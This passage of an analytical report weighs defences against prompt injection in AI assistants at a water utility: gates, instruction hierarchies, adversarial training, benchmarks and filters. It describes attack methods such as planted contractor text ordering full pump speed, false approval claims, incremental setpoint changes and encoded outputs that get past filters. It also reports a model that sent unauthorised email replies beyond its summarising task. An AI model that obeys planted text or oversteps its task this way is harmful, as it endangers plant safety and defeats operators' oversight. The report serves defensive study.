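The researchers tested the gates against adaptive attackers. They trained a second model by trial and error to write injections, then gave it goals it had not practised on. The best attacker achieved 97% of the goals against the ordinary gpt-oss-20b and 10% against the gated version. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99% and 1%. The gates also improved the model's recognition of tool output, as measured by Ye and colleagues' role classifiers.

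An attacker with full access to the model's internals still succeeded, but needed about three times as much computing to do so on half of the test cases. That is a modest obstacle for a well-funded group. The attack requires the model's files, however, and a utility can choose a model whose files are not public.

The gates had other drawbacks. Llama's success at ordinary tasks barely changed on most tests, but on one of the agent benchmarks it fell from 34% to 18%. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, it flagged 11% without the gates and 3% with them. A plant's operators would want their assistant to report an attack as well as ignore it. The older rotation method did much worse in the same study, leaving gpt-oss-20b almost entirely unable to make usable tool calls.

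Researchers can build a partial boundary between instructions and data inside a model, and it is improving, but it is not yet reliable enough to protect a pumping station. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists this separation as an open research problem. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, said much the same at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026.

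### What a perfect boundary would leave open

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave open which sources a model should trust. Shilov and colleagues point out that some tasks require a model to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a software package. A pump manual also consists largely of instructions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an attacker may not need an instruction. Suppose the contractor's report makes no request but falsely states that the operations manager has approved full speed. A model that correctly treats this statement as data, not as an instruction, may still act on it. A rule that rejects every such statement would make the assistant ignore real approvals too.

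In one of their experiments, an automated search for misleading context succeeded in 96.7% of cases against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks. Another experiment gives weaker support. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B only to summarise emails, but it sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of those that claimed prior authorisation. It also replied to 50% of matching emails without that claim, so most of the problem was that the model overstepped its task even when no authorisation was claimed.

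The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. A utility can often check it, for example by keeping approvals in a system that contractors cannot write to. The check then depends on ordinary software rather than the model's judgement.

### What the two joint guides advise

The NCSC also helped write two joint guides on where to use AI. Neither tells operators to keep language models out of industrial plants altogether.

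In their December 2025 guide on operational technology, CISA and its partners observe that language models typically sit on business networks, but they do not make this a rule. They are firmer about physical safety, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they are unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. That advice would still apply if prompt injection were solved. For other kinds of control, they recommend limiting what AI can do without a person's involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system a way back in.

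The May 2026 guide on agents is stricter in one respect. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. But they also recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access and autonomy as experience grows, so an organisation that starts cautiously could eventually give agents access to the controls. They wrote the guide for IT environments and refer readers to the earlier guide for how to govern AI in plants.

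All this advice counts against giving the example utility's assistant a write tool. Controlling a pump that can overfill a tank is not a low-risk task for an agent. CISA would want a person involved in each change, and the rule that David C favours would remove the tool as soon as the assistant read text from a contractor. But the utility is free to ignore the advice, since CISA describes any action under its guide as voluntary and ASD's ACSC offers its material as general guidance.

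### The case for letting models in

Operators and suppliers can reply that keeping models away from controls means giving up some of the benefits of AI. The Record reports that the person who proposed one remedy admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". CISA itself accepts that AI could make plants more efficient, improve decisions and save money.

The available figures are little support for putting language models at the controls, though. Veolia's electricity savings came from a deep-learning system, not a language model. A plant can keep such a system and still deny write access to anything that reads free text. Most of what suppliers promise from language models, such as finding faults and searching manuals, needs only read access.

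Staff shortages are a more sympathetic reason to give a model access to controls. A utility that cannot replace its retiring engineers might reasonably want an assistant that knows the manuals and can make routine adjustments. But CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the system fails. A small, inexperienced crew would be the least able to take over at that point.

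A ban could also lead engineers to use public chatbots without approval, for example by pasting in a fault log or a network diagram. CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, and it counts network diagrams and equipment inventories among the data most valuable to attackers. How often this happens in control rooms is unclear. The risk is a good reason to provide an approved assistant that can read and advise. That assistant would not need write access to controls, because the public chatbot it replaces has none.

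A utility that decides to keep models away from its controls could still buy one inside a replacement controller, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. Some of these devices also need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to require suppliers to disclose such features and to let the operator switch them off.

### What distance does not solve

Even if the model has no write tool, an operator can still change the setpoint and may rely on the model's advice. If planted text leads the model to recommend full speed and the operator enters it, the pump behaves just as it would have after a tool call. The log would show an operator's decision, which makes the cause harder to find.

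An adviser can also make a doubtful source seem reliable. An operator who opens the contractor's report can see who wrote it, but a summary may leave out the name and present the contractor's claim as the utility's own information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a false statement can be enough for an attack, so an adviser that never follows planted instructions could still pass on false information planted by an attacker.

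Files also cross the gap. A model on the business network might draft a control-room script that an engineer later loads into the SCADA system. Although the model never connects to the plant, any error or planted change in the script enters the system unless the engineer finds it.

CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and what they see and hear. This is sound advice for an operator with a second level gauge and time to look at it. In the example, the operator has only five minutes between the alarm and the interlock, and years of good advice from the assistant may have weakened the habit of checking. So even a plant that has removed all of the model's write tools still needs a model that is hard to mislead.

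## The view that better-trained models can make the risk small enough

Developers who train models to resist injection aim to make successful attacks so rare and so difficult that an organisation can accept the remaining risk, as it accepts some risk of fraud or burglary. They do not claim to have built a boundary between instructions and data. Training has an advantage over any defence outside the model because it affects everything the model writes, including advice to an operator, which involves no tool call for other software to block. The recent numbers are also impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in the company's own test, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model.

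### How developers train models to resist

One technique builds on role tags by ranking instructions according to their source. When two instructions conflict, the ranking decides which prevails, as *IH-Benchmark* (2026) puts it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow such a ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Wallace's team used three levels of priority and artificial conversations in which the levels conflicted. They trained GPT-3.5 first on examples of good responses and then on human ratings. At the example utility, the system prompt might allow a setpoint change only when an engineer asks for one. A training example would place a request that breaks this rule in a work order, and reward the model for listing the open jobs and leaving the pump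 alone.

The ranking depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because a trained model gives more influence to any text under a privileged label. If the utility's software pasted the contractor's report into the engineer's message, the model would treat the report as the engineer's own words, and good training would help the attacker. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the ranking brittle, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models failed to follow it. OpenAI's newest models do far better on the company's own test of direct attacks, and GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99% of them.

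Another technique marks outside content so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft researchers introduced a version called spotlighting in 2024. Before the model reads retrieved text, the application puts delimiters around it, inserts a special character between its words or encodes it. Developers use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Marks between the words have an advantage over delimiters, because they identify the text as outside content even in the middle of a long work order.

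As with role tags, nothing forces the model to respect the marks. Chen and colleagues therefore developed StruQ, a method that trains models to recognise the marks it uses. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that such marks guarantee nothing on a model without that training. A utility that buys a finished model can mark its work orders, but it usually depends on the developer to train the model.

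In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the attacks. People are slow at writing attacks, so OpenAI built GPT-Red, a language model that writes them automatically, and trained it alongside a group of defending models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls one source of text, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool. It writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works, and a defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could score well by refusing everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

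On a copy of the scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce its models' normal capabilities.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version "model hardening". Its automated attackers produced injections designed to extract sensitive information, and the company trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. Because the attackers did not know what was in the conversation they were attacking, an injection had to work across many different conversations to score well, as Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains.

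### What the developers measured in 2026

The closest thing to a common scale is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several developers, using attacks from public competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen, and the attacker's goals include stealing or destroying data and making payments. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on this benchmark and from several tests against adaptive attackers.

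| Model and setting | Who ran the test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1: coding, tools and screen control, fixed attacks | Gray Swan, for Anthropic | 1 per scenario | 0.1% |
| The same | The same | 15 per scenario | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra: the same three settings, fixed attacks | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 15 per scenario | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
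| Gemini 3.7 Flash: the same three settings, fixed attacks | Gray Swan, in figures from Anthropic | 15 per scenario | 9.2% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Fable 5.1: coding, adaptive attacker | Gray Swan's attacker, for Anthropic | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1: screen control, adaptive attacker | Gray Swan's attacker, for Anthropic | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
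| Claude Fable 5.1: web browsing, attacks developed on an older Claude model | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra: indirect attacks from GPT-Red | OpenAI | Average over single attempts | 0.21% |

The Claude figures exclude the filters that Anthropic adds specifically against prompt injection. With its strongest set of safeguards on, no attack succeeded in the browsing test.

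In tool use, the setting closest to the example utility, the fixed attacks had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. For most models from other developers, the success rate across the whole benchmark was between 24% and 53% with the same number of attempts, so the choice of model clearly matters.

The 56.87% for coding comes entirely from successful attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to the older model, which received about 64% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on it succeeded.

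That is strong evidence for the newer model's training. The sample is somewhat skewed, though, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have contained the most effective injections. The product also includes the older model, Opus 4.8. Questions about controllers and plant networks might trigger the same classifier, and Opus 4.8 would then read the contractor's report. Adding Anthropic's injection filter reduced the success rate to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

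Google has published fewer absolute figures. For Gemini 3, it reported only improvements over earlier models, as VentureBeat noted. The security vendor PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If true, that would be a very good result for Google, but PromptArmor has a commercial interest in presenting its test as the hardest.

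### The trend since 2025, and its limits

Attack success rates have fallen against all three companies' models. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested an automated attack that repeatedly refines its most promising injections. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. One class of direct attack that GPT-Red found worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

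Anthropic's figures for screen control show a similar fall. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that about 18% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and nearly 80% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Seven months later, the attacker in a similar test succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios. Anthropic has since released a successor, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

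Some of the improvement may be specific to the attacks used in training. On OpenAI's indirect prompt injection test, which uses GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The tests count attempts differently, so the two factors are not strictly comparable. But OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's benchmark is the better guide to how Astra will handle unfamiliar attacks.

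Models from the same company and generation can differ too. The score in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87%, almost 14 times Astra's. A utility that chose the cheaper or faster model in a family based on another member's results could be badly misled. The more powerful model is not always the safer one, either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 in which indirect attacks succeeded more often against Sol than against the other two models, Terra and Luna.

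Comparing developers is harder still. Fable 5.1's 1.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% both come from Gray Swan's benchmark with the same number of attempts, and a gap this large probably reflects a real difference. But Gray Swan used slightly different sets of attacks, and the two developers submitted their models with different safeguards. Attacks also tend to work best on the models that competition entrants wrote them for, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. Anthropic's older figures also need care because Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering.

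None of the settings the developers describe is a control room. The benchmark's goals, such as sending private data to a stranger, are suspicious in themselves. A model may learn to recognise them, but that would not help it with a request to run a pump at full speed. In the closest published test, GPT-Red changed prices and cancelled a customer's order at a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. Changing a price, like changing a pump speed, is routine work for an agent in that role.

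The developers do not say that training will end prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google DeepMind does not claim to prevent all adaptive attacks, and Google says its combined defences push attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to spot. Each time OpenAI scaled up its attacker, it found new attacks that broke existing models, and it plans to keep other safeguards and live monitoring alongside training. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can provide "a false sense of security", citing a study of adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

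### What repetition does to a small rate

A low success rate per attempt can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 39% over 100 attempts and about 99% over 1,000. Halving p roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for the same odds, so training has to reduce p by a large factor to deter someone who can try easily and often.

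Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's figures show how far actual results can differ from the formula's predictions. In an older version of its coding test, 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. With 200 independent attempts per scenario and the same p in every scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in about 18 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in seven. For Claude Opus 5, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding, the formula predicts at least one success in practically all 40 scenarios, but every attempt failed in 13 of them.

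The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed on average across ten utilities. If the rate is 1% at every utility, 100 attempts at any one of them have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the rate is 10% at one utility and zero at the other nine, 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once at the vulnerable utility, but the other nine face no risk. The formula therefore overstates the danger to the average utility when successes are concentrated. But a utility that knows only the average rate can't tell whether it is the vulnerable one.

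Dependence also helps attackers in ways the formula leaves out. Attackers learn from failures, so p can rise from one attempt to the next. They can also reuse a text that works, possibly at every site with the same model and a similar set-up. The example utility's assistant may also read the same report each time an engineer asks about the pump, and because the model's output is partly random, planted text that failed on one reading may succeed on another.

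Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for attackers who send the same email to thousands of strangers, but weaker for someone who has chosen a particular waterworks and can practise elsewhere. GPT-Red practised attacking the vending machine in a simulation that closely mirrored the real system, then used what it had found on the real one. An attacker with a copy of the same commercial model and a guess at the utility's tools could do much the same. The utility might then see only one attempt, which would be far more likely to succeed than any published average suggests.

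### Is any rate low enough for a control system?

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for equipment that prevents accidents. It defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that is rarely needed, such as the interlock on the example tank, may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. GPT-6 Astra fails against about 1 in 480 of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which is within the numerical range for level 2.

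The assistant, however, is part of the ordinary controls, whose failures the interlock is there to catch. Unless these controls are built to the safety standard, IEC 61508 does not let a designer assume that they fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. That rate is a fair benchmark for an assistant with a write tool, because more frequent dangerous failures would require the interlock to act more often than its designers may have planned for.

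If the assistant read one planted text a day and obeyed 0.21% of them, it would make a harmful write about every 16 months on average. To reduce this to once in 11 years, the utility would need a model that obeyed planted texts almost nine times less often, or it would need the texts to arrive no more than about once every nine days, a rate the attacker controls.

An attack success rate is not a failure rate in the standard's sense, mainly because an attacker can choose how and when to make a model fail. The standard's numerical targets concern random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. These failures do not depend on whether someone wants the tank to overflow, so engineers can test many relays, measure how often they fail and expect similar relays to behave similarly. An attacker looks for the inputs on which a model fails, and can wait for the worst moment, such as the day when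 the interlock is out of service for maintenance.

Unlike the failure rate of a batch of relays, a model's measured failure rate can also jump because the tester has become more skilled, even if the model hasn't changed. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its coding attacker, for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Claude Opus 5 had failed in 2.68% of attempts against the old version, and it failed in 90.93% against the new one. Opus 5 had also done better than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker, but it did worse against the new one.

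Redundancy also works differently for models than for relays. If two independent relays each fail once in 100 demands, both will fail together about once in 10,000. A utility cannot get the same benefit by having a second copy of the model approve the first copy's tool calls, because text that misleads one copy may well mislead the other.

IEC 61508 treats design faults separately from random failures, because a design fault produces the same error whenever the same conditions return. The standard controls design faults mainly through requirements on how engineers specify, build and check a system. A model's weakness to certain texts is closer to a design fault than to a random failure, but developers cannot find it by inspecting a specification, since nobody has specified how the model should respond to each possible sentence.

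Published attack success rates are useful for choosing a model and for checking whether an update has made it weaker. A utility that must expose a model to contractors' reports should want the lowest rate it can get, measured by outsiders over many attempts. But no rate published so far would justify relying on the model's resistance alone to protect the pump, and unlike the model's failure rate, the interlock's does not depend on what the contractor wrote.

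## Why filtering alone fails

A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's input or output and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. At the example utility, it would check the contractor's report for planted instructions before the assistant read it, because the assistant might obey them. Filters stop many crude attacks, but they may miss careful ones, and most of what they block may be harmless.

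### How filters work

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. It takes very little computation, and an engineer can see exactly what it blocks. It catches attacks that copy well-known wording, as many do. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injections on public web pages by searching for known phrases.

A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from many examples of harmless and hostile text. It gives each text a score, and the software blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Unlike a list, a classifier can recognise wording it has never seen if it resembles the examples. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes running a classifier either in the application or at the model's provider, where it protects every customer at once. Neither option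 requires changing the model, which suits a utility that buys its model from someone else.

Operators can also ask a second large model to judge whether a text contains an injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with their own small classifier. They built pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present, mostly using injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites. On HTML pages, the classifier caught about 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, as a judge, caught about 97% and wrongly flagged 14%. The classifier cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading large models.

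The 98% figure is probably too high. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a classifier or a list of patterns had flagged, then kept those in which a majority of votes from three large models confirmed an injection. The test therefore excluded any attack that all of these detectors missed.

A separate judge can add some protection even if it is the same kind of model as the one it protects. A model working on a task may follow an injection that it would recognise if asked. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection in a separate test.

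An output check inspects only what the model produces, so the wording of the planted text makes no difference to it. It might search an answer for passwords, or a tool call for a forbidden command. The gateway's range check in the pump example is an output check, and it lets the harmful setpoint through because full speed is within the pump's range.

Most injections on public websites are weak, so a lightweight filter is worth running. When Chen and colleagues replayed a sample of these injections unchanged against seven agents, the injections succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. But after an automated attacker revised them in response to each agent's behaviour, they succeeded in 31% to 95% of tasks.

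### One instruction, endless wordings

David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". A ten-word sentence in which each word has three possible substitutes has 4^10 versions, more than a million, not counting changes in word order or translations.

A classifier can fail on text unlike its training examples, even though it doesn't need a list of versions. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on several kinds of unfamiliar text. One small classifier caught nearly every attack in most subject areas, but only 43.5% of those in text about programming. Work orders are also unusual text, full of abbreviations, part numbers and fragments of controller code. A utility would need to test a filter on its own records before relying on a published score.

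Languages and file formats cause similar problems. In about a quarter of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page. They also gave each detector the same pages in three text formats, each containing the whole injection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three counted. An operator could check every document in all three formats, but would also get the false alarms from all three.

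Developers can extend a filter to translate foreign text and decode common encodings before checking the input, but this covers only the encodings they have thought of. An attacker can use any other encoding the model can interpret, so the filter would have to be able to interpret everything the model can.

### When the model understands more than the filter

Operators usually want a filter to use much less compute and run much faster than the model it guards. But a large model may understand a hint or a code that a small one cannot. Two theoretical papers prove theorems about this concern, one mainly about a model's output and the other mainly about its input.

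*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who gets a forbidden answer past a filter by asking the model to write it in a reversible code, then decoding it. The coded answer should count as forbidden too, since the user can recover the original. But any harmless-looking sentence stands for a forbidden answer in some code. The filter has access only to the sentence, not to the codes the user knows, so it would have to block everything to be certain of stopping every forbidden answer.

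This result assumes that the model can apply any code correctly, that the user may know any code, and that the filter judges meaning instead of checking for a fixed pattern. The paper also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text how it will behave. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and that their main theorem does not rule out filtering a model's input.

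At a waterworks, the theorem matters mostly for information leaks, where someone outside can decode the answer. The pump's gateway accepts a setpoint name and a number without decoding them, so an encoded number would set the wrong speed. Another attack in the same paper, which combines several permitted outputs into a forbidden result, is more relevant to the pump. Ten small, permitted increases can bring the pump to full speed, and a filter that examines one tool call at a time would pass all ten.

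*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on input filters. Given any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, it constructs a model and a source of hostile prompts that make the model produce harmful output. A filter cannot distinguish the hostile prompts from the harmless ones if it runs significantly faster than the model.

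The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers the solver has. In the standard version, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The maker knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them as a shortcut. For example, with n = 77 (7 × 11), r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and then only has to compute 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, so the solver cannot find the primes, and the maker can choose t so that solving takes as long as required.

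In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted instruction. A text generator normally chooses at random between possible next words. Here the puzzle and the encrypted instruction determine those choices instead, so the finished prompt reads like any harmless one. The model runs long enough to recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the instruction, but the filter runs for too short a time to do the same decoding.

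The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the filter cannot see inside the model. It also shows only that some model defeats every fast filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. It looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, which no ordinary assistant does when it reads a work order. Some of their other results hold even against filters slower than the model, but they require the model to share a secret with the attacker or publish a key the attacker can use. That would be a concern if a supplier had sabotaged the model.

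The main theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would roughly double the running cost, and its owner would need a reason to trust it more than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, but only when harm is itself hard to recognise. That limit would not apply to a command to run a pump at full speed when the tank is already 70% full, because it is easy to calculate whether the tank will overfill.

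The theorems show that no supplier can honestly promise a fast filter that works for every possible model and text. Neither paper estimates how often a real filter fails. In practice, a small classifier can even outperform much larger judges on familiar attacks, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

### The same words from different people

A filter that receives only the sentence "raise pump 3 to full speed" has to treat it the same way wherever it came from. The sentence is a proper order when it comes from the operations manager, may be one step of a test when it appears in a pump manual, and is an attack when it is addressed to the assistant in a contractor's report.

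Suppose the same sentence appears in 1,000 records, as a legitimate order in 999 and as an attack in one. The filter makes the fewest mistakes by passing all 1,000. It can block the attack only by also blocking the 999 legitimate orders. More training cannot help, because the cases differ in whether the writer has the authority to give the order, and the filter does not receive that information.

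Attackers can evade filters by making planted text look like routine administration. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many of the texts that got past filters were not obviously harmful. In their view, the filters could not have caught these texts out of context without blocking considerably more harmless ones.

Shire and Kim measured how often filters block harmless text that resembles an attack. One of their classifiers scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but it blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. They also tried every threshold on their three classifiers, retraining the two neural ones five times each. No setting kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking 10% or less of the harmless texts.

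They also added harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on examples written for the benchmark but left many on texts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose these texts to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary documents should be lower. Maintenance procedures may cause more false alarms than most documents because they consist largely of commands and often include steps to override or bypass something.

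A filter would work better if it could also use the identity of each text's author. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences that survive adaptive attackers tend to use properties the attackers cannot easily change, such as provenance. The author's name has to come from the login record, because an attacker can put any name in the text. Once the software has a reliable name, it can enforce a simple rule that contractors may not change setpoints, and nobody needs to judge the wording. The rule still fails if an engineer pastes a contractor's report into their own message.

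### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. An operator runs it on 100,000 documents, one of which contains an attack. The filter will very probably catch the attack, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,999 harmless documents. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = (c × a) / (c × a + f × (1 − a))

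where c is the share of attacks the filter catches, f is the share of harmless documents it flags, and a is the share of documents that contain an attack. With c = 0.99, f = 0.01 and a = 0.00001, the result is about 0.001, or one real alarm in a thousand. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.001%.

Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem. To account for it, they set each filter's threshold so that it flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts, then measured the share of attacks it caught. Their own filter, PromptShield, caught 65.3%, and the best earlier one, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. The table applies this and other published rates to the same 100,000 documents.

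| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | False alarms in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary filter above | 99% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues: own classifier, HTML | 98% | 1.35% | about 1,350 |
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra as judge, HTML | 97% | 14.32% | about 14,300 |
| Chen and colleagues: Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, HTML | 80% | 4.03% | about 4,000 |
| Jacob and colleagues: PromptShield | 65.3% | 0.1% | about 100 |
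| Jacob and colleagues: PromptGuard | 9.4% | 0.1% | about 100 |

The rows come from two different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the filters, and false-alarm rates on a utility's own documents could be higher or lower. But for half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, a hundredth of 0.1%. PromptShield reaches even 0.1% only by missing about a third of the attacks.

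Chen and colleagues' browser-agent study also suggests that filters raise many false alarms. A classifier or a list of patterns flagged about 1.09 million different pages, and large models confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of them. The researchers deliberately made the selection broad, so a filter in actual use might do better. But real attacks can be far rarer than one in 100,000. At the rate that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, a filter that flags 1% of harmless texts would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack.

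A single waterworks handles fewer documents, so the workload is manageable. With 5,000 work orders a year and a 1% false-alarm rate, staff would review about one false alarm a week. But they might dismiss hundreds of these over several years before a real one arrived, and by then they might not read it carefully. If the assistant also reads alarm records and software logs, it could take in 5,000 texts a day, and the same filter would raise 50 false alarms a day.

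Blocking flagged documents automatically spares staff from reviewing them, but it also withholds harmless documents from the assistant. At a plant, these might include a warning about an overheating bearing. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on a benchmark of office tasks. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a filter and 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard.

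### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Published scores for filters and other defences often come from tests on fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied how defences fare against attackers who adapt. They released the study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

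They tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaking. Besides filters, these included special prompts, training methods, and tests that depend on a secret the attacker does not know. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Spotlighting and StruQ, two of the methods for marking outside text, were among those that failed.

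Four of the twelve defences were filters. With an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, an automated attacker succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. These rates count an attack as successful if any of up to 800 attempts in a scenario worked, so they are much higher than the chance that a single attempt gets through. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks. The study also included a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 contestants collectively beat every challenge.

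The study used different benchmarks for different defences, so its figures do not show which of the twelve is best. It also predates the newest models and filters. But an earlier study had a similar result. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than half of the time against every one.

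### What defenders can reply

Developers of filters can object that the attackers in these tests had unrealistic advantages. In Nasr and colleagues' automated tests, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers also assumed ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. A contractor who submits a service report sees no score, and submitting 800 reports would attract attention.

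This objection has some force, but attackers can practise on a copy of a filter, just as they can on a copy of a model. Several of the filters are free to download, and anyone who runs one can see its scores. The contestants still won, even though they did not know which defence they faced and could see only the agent's reasoning and actions. A filter that outsiders cannot obtain gives a utility some protection, as long as they do not find out how it behaves.

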